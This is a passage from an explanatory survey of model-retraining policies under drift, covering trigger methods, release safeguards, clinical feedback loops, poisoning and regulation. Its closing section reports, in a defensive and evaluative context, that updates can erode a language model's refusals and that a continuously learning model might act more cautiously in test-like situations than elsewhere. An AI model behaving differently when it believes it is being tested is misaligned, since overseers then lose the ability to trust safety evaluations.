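The ADWIN trigger had the opposite problem, using only 30% of its budget under gradual drift. Dasari's comparison doesn't account for the value of the unspent part. By rough arithmetic, the fixed schedule retrained about eight more times than ADWIN and avoided about 800 errors after the change, so it is the better policy only if avoiding about 100 errors is worth more than one retraining.

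*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) also compared periodic retraining with a monitoring loop that seldom retrained, and the result depended on the cost of each update. On streams where drift harmed the model, the loop was more expensive than periodic retraining when updates were counted as free, but the difference was no longer detectable when each update cost as much as 50 human reviews. The loop was clearly cheaper on stable data and after a change of language that barely affected the model.

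Dasari also let the model learn from every labelled example between retrainings. None of the 54 comparisons between policies then showed a difference large enough to matter, even with no full retraining. Such updates need immediate labels, which the bank does not have for payments. In a public fraud dataset, 190 of the 428 features had shifted without a consistent loss of accuracy, and ADWIN used its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial configurations. Dasari left this dataset out of the main comparison.

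### Modyn's trigger experiments

Böther and colleagues tested retraining triggers on the dated school portraits, fine-tuning the network on all the data since its last update. They measured accuracy with the model that would have been in use at the time. The last three rows of the table use the MMD distance between embeddings, which needs no labels. AutoDrift triggers when the newest distance is in the top 5% of the last 15, while the others use a fixed threshold.

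| Trigger | Retrainings | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 75 | 93.1% |
| Every three years | 26 | 92.8% |
| AutoDrift | 14 | 92.7% |
| Fixed MMD threshold, one-day window | 8 | 90.1% |
| Fixed MMD threshold, five-day window | 3 | 88% |

Retraining every three years instead of every year required 49 fewer updates and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. Over 75 years with equal numbers of predictions, that loss amounts to 22.5% of one year's predictions, or about 0.5% for each update avoided. Under the cost objective, with a year as the period, yearly retraining is therefore worthwhile only if α is below 0.005. By the same calculation, AutoDrift has the lowest total cost of the policies in the table when α is between about 0.006 and 0.32. Above that range, the policy with three retrainings has the lowest total cost.

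All these policies trained on the same total number of portraits, so updating less often mostly saved validation and release work rather than computation. The fixed MMD thresholds were also among several the researchers tried on the same data, and a team could not have known in advance which would work.

AutoDrift needs less tuning, but it acts partly as a schedule because, if successive distances were independent and nothing changed, the newest would still exceed all 15 earlier ones about once every 16 checks. Like other tests on inputs, it would also miss the new grocery frauds.

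Triggers based on accuracy worked well on the portraits when labels were available, but their thresholds were hard to choose. On about two million research paper titles, a trigger that fired when accuracy fell below 75% led to 154 retrainings, while one set at 70% led to 12. AutoDrift retrained the model 30 times, and the model's top two guesses included the correct subject for 73.8% of titles.

### CARA: tuning the trigger to the cost

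Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, developed CARA, which uses past data to find the trigger setting with the lowest total cost. It estimates the staleness cost for the inputs that customers are sending now. For a live input q, the estimate is

staleness(q) = average over recent labelled examples x of [similarity(q, x) × loss on x]

CARA adds this up over all live inputs, then subtracts the same sum computed with the labelled data from the time of training. Errors therefore count only if they are new and occur on examples similar to the live inputs. For example, if the model has started misreading invoices from a supplier that no longer sends them, the staleness cost stays low.

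The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train a model on each of a series of past batches, and compute the staleness cost of using each model on every later batch.
2. Choose the form of the rule. CARA can retrain when the current staleness cost exceeds a threshold, when the total since the last retraining exceeds a threshold, or at a fixed interval.
3. Search for the threshold or interval that would have given the lowest total of staleness and retraining costs on the past batches.
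4. Apply that setting to new batches without changing it.

In the steady invoice example, all three rules can lead to the same schedule. The bank can retrain when the additional error reaches 10 points, when the additional error summed over the weeks reaches 50 points, or every 10 weeks. The 50-point threshold equals α, so the second rule triggers once the accumulated errors have cost as much as an update. If the error instead jumps by two points and stays there, the first rule never triggers, the second triggers after 25 weeks, and the third still triggers every 10 weeks.

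CARA's staleness estimate does not directly measure additional errors. Suppose all live invoices come from one supplier, which accounts for half of the labelled data, and the model's error rate on that supplier has risen from 2% to 10%. If similarity is 1 between invoices from the same supplier and 0 otherwise, the estimate is 0.5 × 10% − 0.5 × 2%, or 4 points, although the real increase is 8. The scale of the estimate depends on how the team defines similarity, so the team needs to set the retraining cost on the same scale.

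Mahadevan and Mathioudakis compared the rules with the lowest-cost schedule possible, which they found by dynamic programming with full knowledge of later data. The table shows how much more each policy cost than that schedule, averaged over a range of retraining costs.

| Data | CARA, current threshold | CARA, cumulative threshold | CARA, fixed interval | No retraining | ADWIN | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
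| Electricity prices | 8% | 40% | 64% | 17% | 286% | 157% |
| Flight delays | 6% | 5% | 5% | 141% | 86% | 100% |
| Forest cover | 26% | 28% | 38% | 189% | 74% | 57% |

The comparison favours CARA because it measures cost with CARA's own staleness estimate. According to the paper's summary, CARA was also more accurate than the drift detectors, but the detailed results do not support this for the threshold version. That version averaged 68% accuracy on electricity prices, compared with 72% for ADWIN, and 66% on forest cover, compared with 80%. Its advantage was that it retrained far less often than ADWIN, about 2 times instead of 20 on electricity prices and 17 instead of 43 on forest cover.

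A simpler rule, which retrains whenever the staleness cost of the current batch alone exceeds the cost of retraining, did nearly as well without any tuning. Its average cost was 11% above the best schedule for electricity prices, 9% for flight delays and 26% for forest cover. In the invoice example, however, this rule would wait until the error rate had risen by 50 percentage points, so it suits slow decay poorly.

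### UPF: forecasting the errors of future models

CARA keeps the setting it learned from past batches. Regol and colleagues' method, the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster or UPF, instead forecasts the errors of the current model and of models that the team has not yet trained. It works as follows:

1. Train models on a few past datasets and measure each model's error on every later dataset.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts error from the date of training, the date of use, the time between them and measures of how much the data have changed.
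3. Turn each prediction into a probability distribution, to allow for forecasting errors.
4. Use these distributions to estimate the total future cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model, including the later retrainings that the same rule would choose.
5. Retrain if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower with retraining than without.
6. Add the newly observed errors to the data, refit the regression and repeat in the next period.

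Suppose three periods remain. The current model's predicted error rates are 20%, 24% and 28%, and those of a model trained now are 14%, 16% and 18%. Ignoring uncertainty and later retrainings, the total cost is 0.72 for keeping the current model and 0.48 + α for retraining, so retraining is better if α is 0.1 but not if it is 0.3. UPF also accounts for the uncertainty of the two forecasts by comparing high percentiles rather than averages.

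Regol and colleagues tested UPF over a range of cost ratios, from free retraining to the point where even the best schedule included no retraining. They compared it with an oracle, a schedule computed with knowledge of all future errors. The table shows the percentage by which each method's cost exceeded the oracle's, calculated from their results. The CARA figures are for its best version on each dataset.

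| Data | UPF | CARA | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 6.5% | 12.1% | 16.0% |
| Artificial covariate shift | 2.8% | 3.1% | 21.7% |
| Artificial concept drift | 6.5% | 15.8% | 20.1% |
| Flight delays | 2.5% | 2.0% | 18.2% |
| Fake reviews on Yelp | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Reviews of computer games | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Wildlife photographs | 22.1% | 50.3% | 49.6% |

UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets. On flight delays, CARA's cost was about 0.5% lower, a statistically significant difference. The differences were also small on both review datasets, where even ADWIN came within 2% of the oracle. UPF's gains on wildlife photographs were much larger, but they were measured over three trials, compared with ten for the other datasets.

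On the electricity price data with α set to 0.1, the oracle retrained 5.6 times on average, for a total cost of 1.93. UPF retrained 2.5 times at a cost of 2.24, while the lowest-cost version of CARA, which uses a fixed interval, retrained once at a cost of 2.54. Both methods therefore retrained too rarely, but UPF came closer to the oracle.

UPF's advantage over CARA's two threshold versions is doubtful when α is 0.9, where UPF's reported cost was 2.69 and theirs was 2.78. Neither threshold version ever retrained, and neither did the oracle, so all three must have the same cost on the same data. Yet the oracle's reported cost was 2.68, so the gap between CARA and UPF may come from differences between trials rather than from better decisions.

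UPF was fairly robust to errors in α. On the computer game reviews, the total cost rose by more than 1% only when the estimate of α was far from the true value. Overestimating α did more harm than underestimating it. Using the 95th percentile instead of the median lowered the cost on five of the six datasets, all but electricity prices.

UPF needs a history of errors whose pattern continues. In the main experiments, it started with data from the current period and seven past ones. If the bank must wait 120 days for reliable fraud labels, its latest observed errors will be four months old, and UPF will have to forecast that much further ahead. A new kind of fraud with no precedent in the error history would also be hard to forecast.

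### RCCDA: staying within a budget

Some teams have a fixed budget and cannot spend more, however useful an update would be. A small device, for example, may have enough power to update its model in only a tenth of all time steps. Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues (2025), in *RCCDA*, enforce such a limit with a record of overspending, which they call a virtual queue. Let u be the cost of one update, b the permitted average spending per step and Q the current overspend. The algorithm works as follows:

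1. Start with Q = 0.
2. At each step, estimate the gain G from an update. In the experiments, G depended on how far the current loss was above its lowest past value and on how much it had just risen.
3. Update the model if V · G > uQ + u²/2 − ub, where V sets the importance of accuracy.
4. If the model was updated, add u to Q. In either case, subtract b, and set Q to zero if the result is negative.

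Suppose an update uses 1 unit of the budget and the permitted average is 0.1 units per step. With no overspend, V · G must exceed 0.4 to justify an update. After an update, Q is 0.9 and the threshold rises to 1.3. The threshold then falls by 0.1 at each step without an update, returning to 0.4 after nine steps. A severe loss of accuracy can still justify another update before then, but the team has to compensate with fewer updates later.

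Piaseczny and colleagues prove that average spending approaches the permitted level over time, assuming the algorithm perfectly estimates the gain from each update. If every update uses the same amount of the budget, the budget should hold even with poor but bounded estimates, because a large enough overspend blocks all further updates. Poor estimates can still waste the budget on updates that do little good, and the paper's theory does not cover the accuracy of the estimator the researchers used.

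In the experiments, the algorithm could update the model in at most 10% of the 250 steps. The table gives average accuracy on PACS, a set of images in styles such as photographs and sketches, as images in new styles replaced the old ones. The loss trigger updated the model when the loss exceeded its recent maximum and updates remained in the budget.

| Drift | RCCDA | Fixed schedule | Loss trigger |
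|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden bursts | 72.8% | 65.1% | 67.4% |
| One slow change and return | 72.0% | 65.5% | 71.7% |
| Repeated slow changes | 67.0% | 61.0% | 54.5% |
| Random changes | 73.0% | 55.3% | 58.4% |

RCCDA's gains over a fixed schedule were largest when changes came at random times. On images of digits, its lead ranged from 1.5 points for repeated slow changes to 7.8 for sudden bursts. The results varied by several points between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Each update was a short round of fine-tuning, and labels were available at every step to measure the loss, so the experiments do not show how well the method would schedule a few expensive retrainings when labels arrive late.

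### How long a change will last

If a sudden change occurs and the bank has a limited training budget, it can retrain immediately or wait to see whether the change lasts. *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift* (Beytur, Vikalo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the better choice depends on how much longer the new conditions are expected to last.

If the expected remaining duration of a change stays constant or shrinks with time, as in a sales season of known length, the best policy is to train at full speed straight after the change and stop when the training allowance for it is used up. If the expected remaining duration grows with time, waiting before training is better. Suppose nine in ten new fraud tricks disappear after a week and the rest last 50 weeks. A new trick has an expected duration of 5.9 weeks, but one that has survived its first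 week is expected to last another 49. A bank that waits a week avoids the cost of training on the short-lived tricks.

In a simulation with a constant expected remaining duration, training immediately reduced average loss by up to 71.8% compared with spreading the same amount of training evenly over time. According to the simulation's equations, that reduction requires a budget of a fifth of the maximum training rate. It would fall to about 26% with a budget of a twentieth, and to less than 1% with a two-hundredth, because there would be too little training for its timing to matter much.

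Beytur and colleagues assume that the time of each change is known and that data from the new conditions are available at once. The bank would first have to detect a new type of fraud and wait for labels. By then, many short-lived frauds would have disappeared, so label delay already imposes part of the wait before retraining.

### DARE: learning the policy from rewards

A team can also let an algorithm learn from the results of its earlier decisions. Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, present such a system, called DARE. It uses LinUCB, a standard algorithm for choosing between actions whose rewards are uncertain:

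1. Describe the current state with measures of drift and recent performance.
2. Predict the reward of fine-tuning and of waiting, with a separate linear formula for each.
3. Add a bonus to each prediction that is larger when the algorithm has little experience of that action in similar states.
4. Take the action with the higher total.
5. When the labels arrive, compute the reward and update the formula for that action.

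The reward rises with performance gains and falls with computing time. It also includes a fixed penalty for every update and a bonus for waiting when drift is low.

Valli V and Ji tested DARE on 120,000 flights, about 17.5% of which arrived more than 15 minutes late. The table shows averages over six runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on late and punctual flights, so random guessing scores 0.5.

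| Policy | Share of batches with an update | Update time | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 batches | 9.9% | 2.29 seconds | 0.172 | 0.509 |
| After persistent drift | 11.5% | 1.85 seconds | 0.155 | 0.500 |
| DARE | 1.6% | 0.27 seconds | 0.207 | 0.506 |

DARE had the highest F1 score and reduced update time by 88% compared with updating every 10 batches. But all the models performed close to random guessing, as Valli V and Ji acknowledge. Predicting that every flight will be late would give an F1 score of about 0.30, well above DARE's 0.207, without any training. The experiment therefore can't show that DARE preserves a useful model's accuracy. DARE also saved only about two seconds of computing time over the whole dataset, so the time updates took was hardly a reason to avoid them.

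The comparison with no retraining does not help either, because every measure in that row of the results is zero, including balanced accuracy. A model that always gave the same answer would have a balanced accuracy of 0.5, so this baseline was probably not evaluated properly.

DARE's F1 score rose from 0.206 when labels arrived without delay to 0.223 when they arrived ten batches late, while the number of updates fell from about nine to eight. Valli V and Ji interpret this as robustness to delay, but it may only mean that the updates improved the classifier very little.

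The choice of reward had a much larger effect on DARE's behaviour. DARE updated the model about 8 times per run when the reward measured improvements in F1, and about 169 times when it measured improvements in accuracy. With the accuracy reward, the F1 score fell from 0.229 to 0.181. For a bank with rare frauds, a reward based on accuracy would likewise give little weight to missed frauds. The cost objective has the same weakness if it assigns every error the same cost. The bank should therefore replace the error rate with the average cost of the filter's mistakes, counting a missed fraud as the amount lost and a false alarm as the cost of checking it.

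## Checking and releasing the retrained model

A retrained model is only a candidate for release, because it can be worse than the model it would replace. *MLHOps* (2023), a review of machine learning in healthcare, notes that changes to a model can lower its performance and introduce bias. Ordinary tests can miss these problems when the test data have the same fault as the training data.

### Corrupted data and lost subgroups

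If the bank retrains its fraud filter while a payment processor is sending some amounts in cents, the new filter learns that amounts in the thousands are usually genuine. It does well on held-out payments from the same weeks, since they contain the same error. Once the processor repairs the feed, the filter lets through frauds of €4,000. Testing the filter on payments from before the fault would reveal the problem before release.

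A candidate can also improve on average while getting worse for a small group. Suppose customers over 75 make 5% of payments, and retraining raises the error rate on their payments from 2% to 6%. If the rate for everyone else falls from 2.5% to 1.8%, the overall rate still falls from about 2.5% to 2%. This can happen if the new training data contain few payments from older customers, or if fine-tuning overwrites what the filter had learned about their payments.

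A random sample of 300 labelled payments would include about 15 from older customers, and the bank would expect one error among them at the new error rate and 0.3 at the old rate. To detect the increase, it would need a separate sample of perhaps 500 payments from this group, in which it would expect about 30 errors instead of 10. It has to choose which groups to check in advance, because among many small groups a few will look worse by chance.

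### Learning from outcomes the model has changed

Suppose 100 patients a month show a warning sign, and 30 of them would die under ordinary care. A model flags them all, doctors treat them early, and only 10 die. A model retrained on these records predicts a 10% risk. If doctors give early treatment only when the risk exceeds 20%, they stop treating these patients early and 30 die again. The next retraining raises the predicted risk again. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on such feedback, lists underestimated risk and oscillating predictions among the dangers.

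Vaid and colleagues measured the problem in a simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions, which ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days after admission. The data came from Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*. The researchers simulated three situations:

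- A hospital used a mortality model and then retrained it once. The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged.
- A hospital used a kidney-injury model and then built a new mortality model from the resulting records. The mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.
- A hospital used both models at the same time. Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

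Gotkine (2023) adds that the retraining comparison held sensitivity, the share of deaths the model flags, at 90%, so the loss consists entirely of extra false alarms. If specificity started at 80% and the reported losses are relative, it would fall to between 49% and 73%, and the model would flag 27 to 51 of every 100 survivors instead of 20. These figures depend on how the simulated doctors responded to the predictions.

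Retraining helps when the predictions have not affected the outcomes. Williams and colleagues tested their hospital admission model on past records and found that retraining it every six months raised its average AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893.

Feedback can also make a wrong prediction come true. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hypothetical model that predicts 9% survival for certain transplant patients with lung failure. The hospital offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival, so these patients go without it and die. The retrained model then predicts 0% survival, and such patients never benefit from later improvements in the treatment.

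A simple equation shows how such errors can grow. Let s be the part of the outcomes that the model does not affect, and let feedback add r times the current prediction f_t. Retraining then gives

f_{t+1} = s + r · f_t

With r = 0.5, the predictions settle at twice s. With r above 1, they can grow without limit. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that rescaling the predictions after each round makes them approach the direction of s, even under strong positive feedback of a simple form. This would preserve the ranking of cases, but the team would still have to find the correct level of risk.

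Feedback distorts monitoring as well as training. In the example of the warning sign, 30% of flagged patients would have died without early treatment, but only 10% die with it. The model seems to have lost two-thirds of its precision, although its predictions are as good as before. A team that retrains in response to this false alarm would train on the altered outcomes.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction:

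precision without intervention = observed precision − (model's effect on the death rate)/(share of patients flagged)

If the 100 flagged patients are among 1,000, preventing 20 deaths lowers the death rate by 0.02. The corrected precision is 0.10 + 0.02/0.10 = 30%, which matches the true precision. In the paper's simulations, observed sensitivity was off by about 40% and precision by about 65% when the share of patients receiving the intervention rose by 16 percentage points, while the corrected figures stayed close to the truth. But to apply the correction, the hospital must know how well the treatment works, and an unrecorded difference between treated and untreated patients would bias the result.

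Stable accuracy does not prove that a model is safe. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients through the decisions it prompts and still rank them well by risk after it is deployed.

The most direct remedy is to collect some outcomes that the model has not influenced. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe updating requires current data on patients treated without the model. Ansari and colleagues object that withholding a useful model may put those patients at risk. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomising whole hospitals or teams, or predicting each patient's outcome under a stated treatment. Trials are slow and expensive, and such predictions need either trial data or strong assumptions.

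Older records are another source of unaffected outcomes. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites a study of feedback loops in which retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone. However, old records also dilute recent changes.

The bank faces the same problem with blocked payments. If it labels them all as fraud, the retrained filter learns to repeat the old one's false alarms. The bank can instead let through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked and give each an importance weight of 20. If it would have blocked 1,000 payments, lets 50 through and finds that 10 are genuine, it estimates 200 false alarms, with a standard error of about 57. The bank may want to exclude very large payments from this test, but then it learns nothing about false alarms among them.

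### Planted training examples

Poisoning means putting examples into the training data to change what a model learns. Some attackers want to make the whole model less accurate. Others want it to fail only on one narrow kind of input, so its overall accuracy hardly changes and an ordinary test doesn't detect the attack. Retraining a model on data from the public gives outsiders some chance to poison it.

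Rules for selecting which data to label can greatly increase an attacker's influence. Suppose an attacker planted 50 of November's 100,000 payments and the bank labels 1,000. A random sample would contain 0.5 planted payments on average, and about 60% of the time it would contain none. A novelty rule could select all 50 if they look unusual enough, and they would then make up 5% of the new labels.

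Rules that favour a high loss have a similar weakness. A planted example with a false label contradicts what the model has learned, so it has a high loss and is selected often. In gradient-norm sampling, the correct weights offset this more frequent selection, so the example's average influence does not increase. The weights do not remove the poison, though, because the example still counts as much as any other.

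The bank can limit the damage by capping the number of training examples from any one customer, merchant or device. Investigators should check the labels of unusual and high-loss payments before training, since a customer's failure to dispute a payment is weak evidence that it was genuine. The bank should not delete every unusual example, because new frauds are unusual too. It should also keep a test set that outsiders cannot influence, and a record of the examples used to train each version so that it can remove bad ones and retrain.

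### Shadow testing, canary release and rollback

Offline tests cannot cover everything that happens in live use, so teams expose a candidate to live traffic in stages.

1. Test the candidate offline on recent data, on older clean data and on each important subgroup.
2. Run a shadow test. Both models score the same live inputs, but only the old model's predictions take effect.
3. Start a canary release. The candidate makes the decisions for a small random share of inputs, and the team compares its results with the old model's.
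4. Give the candidate all the traffic, and keep the old model running in the background for comparison.
5. Promote the candidate if it has done better, or roll back to the old model if it has done worse.

A shadow test puts no customers at risk, but it can't show the effects of decisions that nobody carries out. If the old filter blocks a payment that the candidate would allow, the bank never learns whether the candidate was right. A canary release shows this, but it risks losses on a share of the payments.

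*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* gives precise rules for steps 3 to 5. The candidate receives 20% of the traffic until 300 of its inputs have labels, then all of it until another 600 do. The system rolls back in any of these cases:

- The candidate's accuracy is more than 3 percentage points below the old model's.
- The candidate does worse than always predicting the most common class.
- The input data look corrupted for several checks in a row, for example because a feature is stuck at one value.
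- The labels fail to arrive within a time limit.

If none of these happens, the system promotes the candidate only on positive evidence. It ignores inputs on which both models were right or both were wrong. With n_new inputs that only the candidate got right and n_old that only the old model got right, promotion requires

(n_new − n_old)/√(n_new + n_old) ≥ 1

If the counts are 30 and 20, the result is 1.41 and the system promotes the candidate. If they are 25 and 20, it is 0.75 and the old model stays. A candidate exactly as good as the old model would pass about 16% of the time, so the rule is much looser than a conventional significance test.

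Disagreement between the two models is a poor reason for rollback when labels are missing, because a good candidate should disagree with the outdated model after concept drift. The study's system therefore rolls back without labels only if the candidate makes the same prediction for almost every input, the old model's predictions still vary, and the two models often disagree.

The bank would have to change these settings. A candidate with a 5.4% error rate is within 3 points of a filter with a 2.5% error rate, so it could handle all the traffic before the promotion test rejected it. Label delay is a bigger obstacle, because the full cycle has to wait for labels for training, for the canary and for the test on all traffic. With a 120-day dispute window, those three waits alone would take almost a year, so the bank would need investigators to label a random sample of payments from each model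 within days.

### The Retrain-Alert-Rollback study

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* tests whether such safeguards are worth using. Its policy, RAR, retrains only if three conditions hold: a drift detector has raised an alarm, at least 70% of the training window has labels, and accuracy has fallen by at least 5 points. If there are signs of trouble but not all three conditions hold, RAR alerts a person and keeps the old model. Every retrained model goes through the two-stage test described above.

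The researchers compared RAR with six baselines:

- never retraining
- retraining every 2,700 examples
- retraining whenever the ADWIN detector raises an alarm, with immediate release
- the same detector trigger followed by a canary release
- sending alerts without ever retraining
- a detector trigger that retrains only if the expected gain exceeds the cost.

They used eight real data streams and five made by adding drift or corruption to real ones. Labels arrived 800 examples late. The policies that use a canary ran 30 times on each stream, with different inputs going to the candidate each time. The score was

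correct predictions − ρ · (retrainings + 0.05 × alerts + 0.2 × rollbacks)

Here ρ is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of a single error. The cost ratio α is the same retraining cost divided by the cost of getting all N predictions in a period wrong, so α = ρ/N. With 10,000 invoices a week, the invoice reader's α of 0.5 corresponds to a ρ of 5,000.

The researchers wrote down six hypotheses before the main experiment. Their plan was not under version control at the time, so their own records are the only evidence that the hypotheses came first.

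| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| RAR beats every baseline in most settings | Not supported |
| Rollbacks reduce the losses from corrupted data | Not supported |
| Alerts prevent needless retraining without lowering the score | RAR retrained less before the drift on all five artificial streams, but scored below the detector trigger on four |
| Each type of drift calls mainly for a different response | Mostly not supported; RAR retrained least often under abrupt drift, where the researchers expected the most |
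| A canary reduces the cost of each bad retraining | Not tested as planned; total scores were mostly lower with a canary |
| Different waiting periods after corruption and after a failed canary speed up recovery | No difference in the planned test |

The researchers originally chose values of ρ from 0.1 to 5. In that range, the penalty for retraining is so small that the simplest policies score highest. At ρ = 1, either the fixed schedule or the detector trigger with immediate release had or tied for the highest score on every stream. RAR beat the detector trigger on three of the 13 streams.

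RAR did better when retraining was more expensive. On four streams, it beat the fixed schedule, the detector trigger with immediate release and no retraining all at once, within these ranges:

| Stream | Range of ρ |
|---|---|
| Electricity prices, with a spell of corrupted inputs and then reversed labels | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest cover, original data | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover, with gradually added label errors | 162 to 1,984 |
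| Electricity prices, with reversed labels | 237 to 961 |

RAR's extra accuracy checks cost more than they save below each range, and never retraining is better above it. The invoice reader's ρ of 5,000 is above all four ranges. The four streams come from only two datasets. The gains can also be small, as on the first stream at ρ = 100, where RAR's lead over the fixed schedule was worth about 580 correct predictions out of roughly 45,000.

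RAR compared less favorably with the policy that weighs expected gains against costs. At ρ = 100, RAR scored higher on five of the 13 streams. At ρ = 1,000, it scored higher on five and clearly lower on seven.

RAR also needs enough time between changes to complete a full cycle, which takes about 6,390 examples with the study's settings. At ρ = 1, RAR beat the detector trigger on two of the three streams with long enough gaps. On four others, where changes came too fast, it lost three times and drew once. One of the two wins became a loss when the researchers used a different kind of classifier, so the evidence for this pattern is weak.

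Most surprisingly, removing the canary from RAR at ρ = 1 raised the score on 11 of 13 streams, lowered it on one and made no difference on the last. Adding a canary to the detector trigger lowered the score on 11 streams and raised it on one. The canary rejected many candidates that would have been improvements, with up to 57 rollbacks in a run. It also delayed the good candidates it accepted, because the old model kept 80% of the traffic for about 2,300 examples after each retraining.

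Canaries can still be worthwhile despite these results, because the study's score counts every error equally and adds no extra penalty for a disastrous release. In the invoice example, bad releases cost the bank an average of $1,000 per retraining. Suppose the bank runs a one-week canary on 20% of invoices, and the damage from a bad release is proportional to its share of the traffic. If the canary catches every bad release, it saves $800 per retraining on average. Retraining after ten weeks removes 10 points of error, worth $1,000 a week, so leaving 80% of invoices with the old model for another week costs $800, and the canary just breaks even. It would save money if bad releases were more common or more expensive, and lose money if retraining removed much more error.

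The test of corrupted data has a similar limit. The corruption was subtle enough to escape the input checks, and in 22 of 30 runs RAR rolled back for poor performance at least once after the corruption began. At ρ = 1, RAR's total of errors and their equivalent was still 25,819 higher than the detector trigger's. But it was 28,735 higher on the same flight data without added corruption, so the corruption probably explains little of the gap. The corruption also lasted until the end of the stream, so no model that had adapted to the faulty data was tested on a repaired feed, which is when the bank's filter would fail.

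The safeguards reduced needless retraining. On the electricity data, RAR retrained twice before the researchers reversed the labels, while the detector trigger retrained 17 times. On a stream of poker hands with no known drift, RAR never retrained or rolled back, while the fixed schedule retrained 379 times for no gain.

After the planned test of waiting periods showed no difference, the researchers built another stream in which real drift began soon after a spell of corruption. RAR resumed retraining once the inputs looked clean, while a version with a fixed waiting period was still locked when the drift began, and RAR's accuracy was 4.5 points higher. This shows that such a difference can occur, but the researchers chose the timing to produce it, and both versions would have been locked if the drift had begun 200 examples earlier.

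The best canary settings varied between streams. Sending 10% of traffic to the candidate instead of 20% raised the score by 12,384 on one stream and lowered it by 2,945 on another. A team should therefore test these settings on its own past data, as it would test a drift detector.

### What regulators require of updates

A manufacturer of medical devices may need new regulatory permission when it changes a model. In the United States, it can avoid a separate application for each update by agreeing the changes in advance with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agreement is called a predetermined change control plan. Current guidance is in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a final document from August 2025. It recommends that a plan describe:

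- the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- how it will develop, validate and release them
- what effects they could have on safety and performance.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the application for the device. The guidance covers the three main routes to the US market: clearance of devices similar to existing ones, classification of new types of device with low or moderate risk, and approval of high-risk devices. It also covers labelling and quality systems, and explains which changes still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

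The guidance is not binding. Knobbe Martens, a law firm, quotes the FDA's statement that such documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". The legal basis is section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Innolitics' *2024 Draft FDA Guidance* reproduces. Under that section, a change to an approved device does not need a supplemental application if it is consistent with an approved plan. A hospital model could therefore be retrained every six months under a fixed procedure, but a change outside the plan would need its own assessment.

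Regulators will probably issue more guidance. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on topics including monitoring after release. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has also issued guidance on change control plans for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

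Article 72 of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. They must follow a written monitoring plan, which is part of the system's technical documentation.

Under Article 43 of the Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the legal requirements. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes do not count as substantial if the provider specified and documented them at the first assessment. This resembles the American approach but applies well beyond medicine.

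The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but exempts the detection of financial fraud. Article 72 would therefore apply to a bank's consumer lending model but not to its fraud filter. The Act as adopted in 2024 set most high-risk duties to start in August 2026. The European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, so providers need to check the dates in the current consolidated text.

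### Retesting updated language models

A safety test of a language model describes only the version tested. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that the same parameters hold both its abilities and its tendency to refuse harmful requests. An update meant to teach a model about new software can therefore weaken its refusals, even if the new training data contain nothing harmful. It can also give the model abilities that the earlier test did not find.

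Suppose a model refused all 300 harmful requests in a test. If the requests were a random sample of those that matter, its failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. This bound does not apply to the updated model until the team repeats the test. If the update has raised the failure rate to 1%, a test with 300 requests has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, but a test with 50 has only a 39% chance.

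The cost of retraining includes these tests. Expensive safety tests are therefore a reason to make fewer, larger updates, as expensive validation is for the bank.

Most language models keep their parameters fixed between updates, so there is a definite version to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is mainly concerned with future models that would learn continuously from their users. It describes a hypothetical programming assistant that learns from security researchers how to exploit software flaws. The assistant also learns that people who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate reason, so it refuses less often. The feedback resembles that in the hospital models, because the assistant's answers affect the reactions it learns from.

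Testing more often would not fully solve this problem, because a model that also learns from the test conversations may become more cautious in situations that look like tests and stay less cautious elsewhere. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may change from its tested version before it is retested, logging what it learns, and keeping the parts responsible for safety separate from those that learn. It also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still in place. None of these methods is mature. For now, testing a fixed version before each release gives a clearer result than testing a model that keeps changing.
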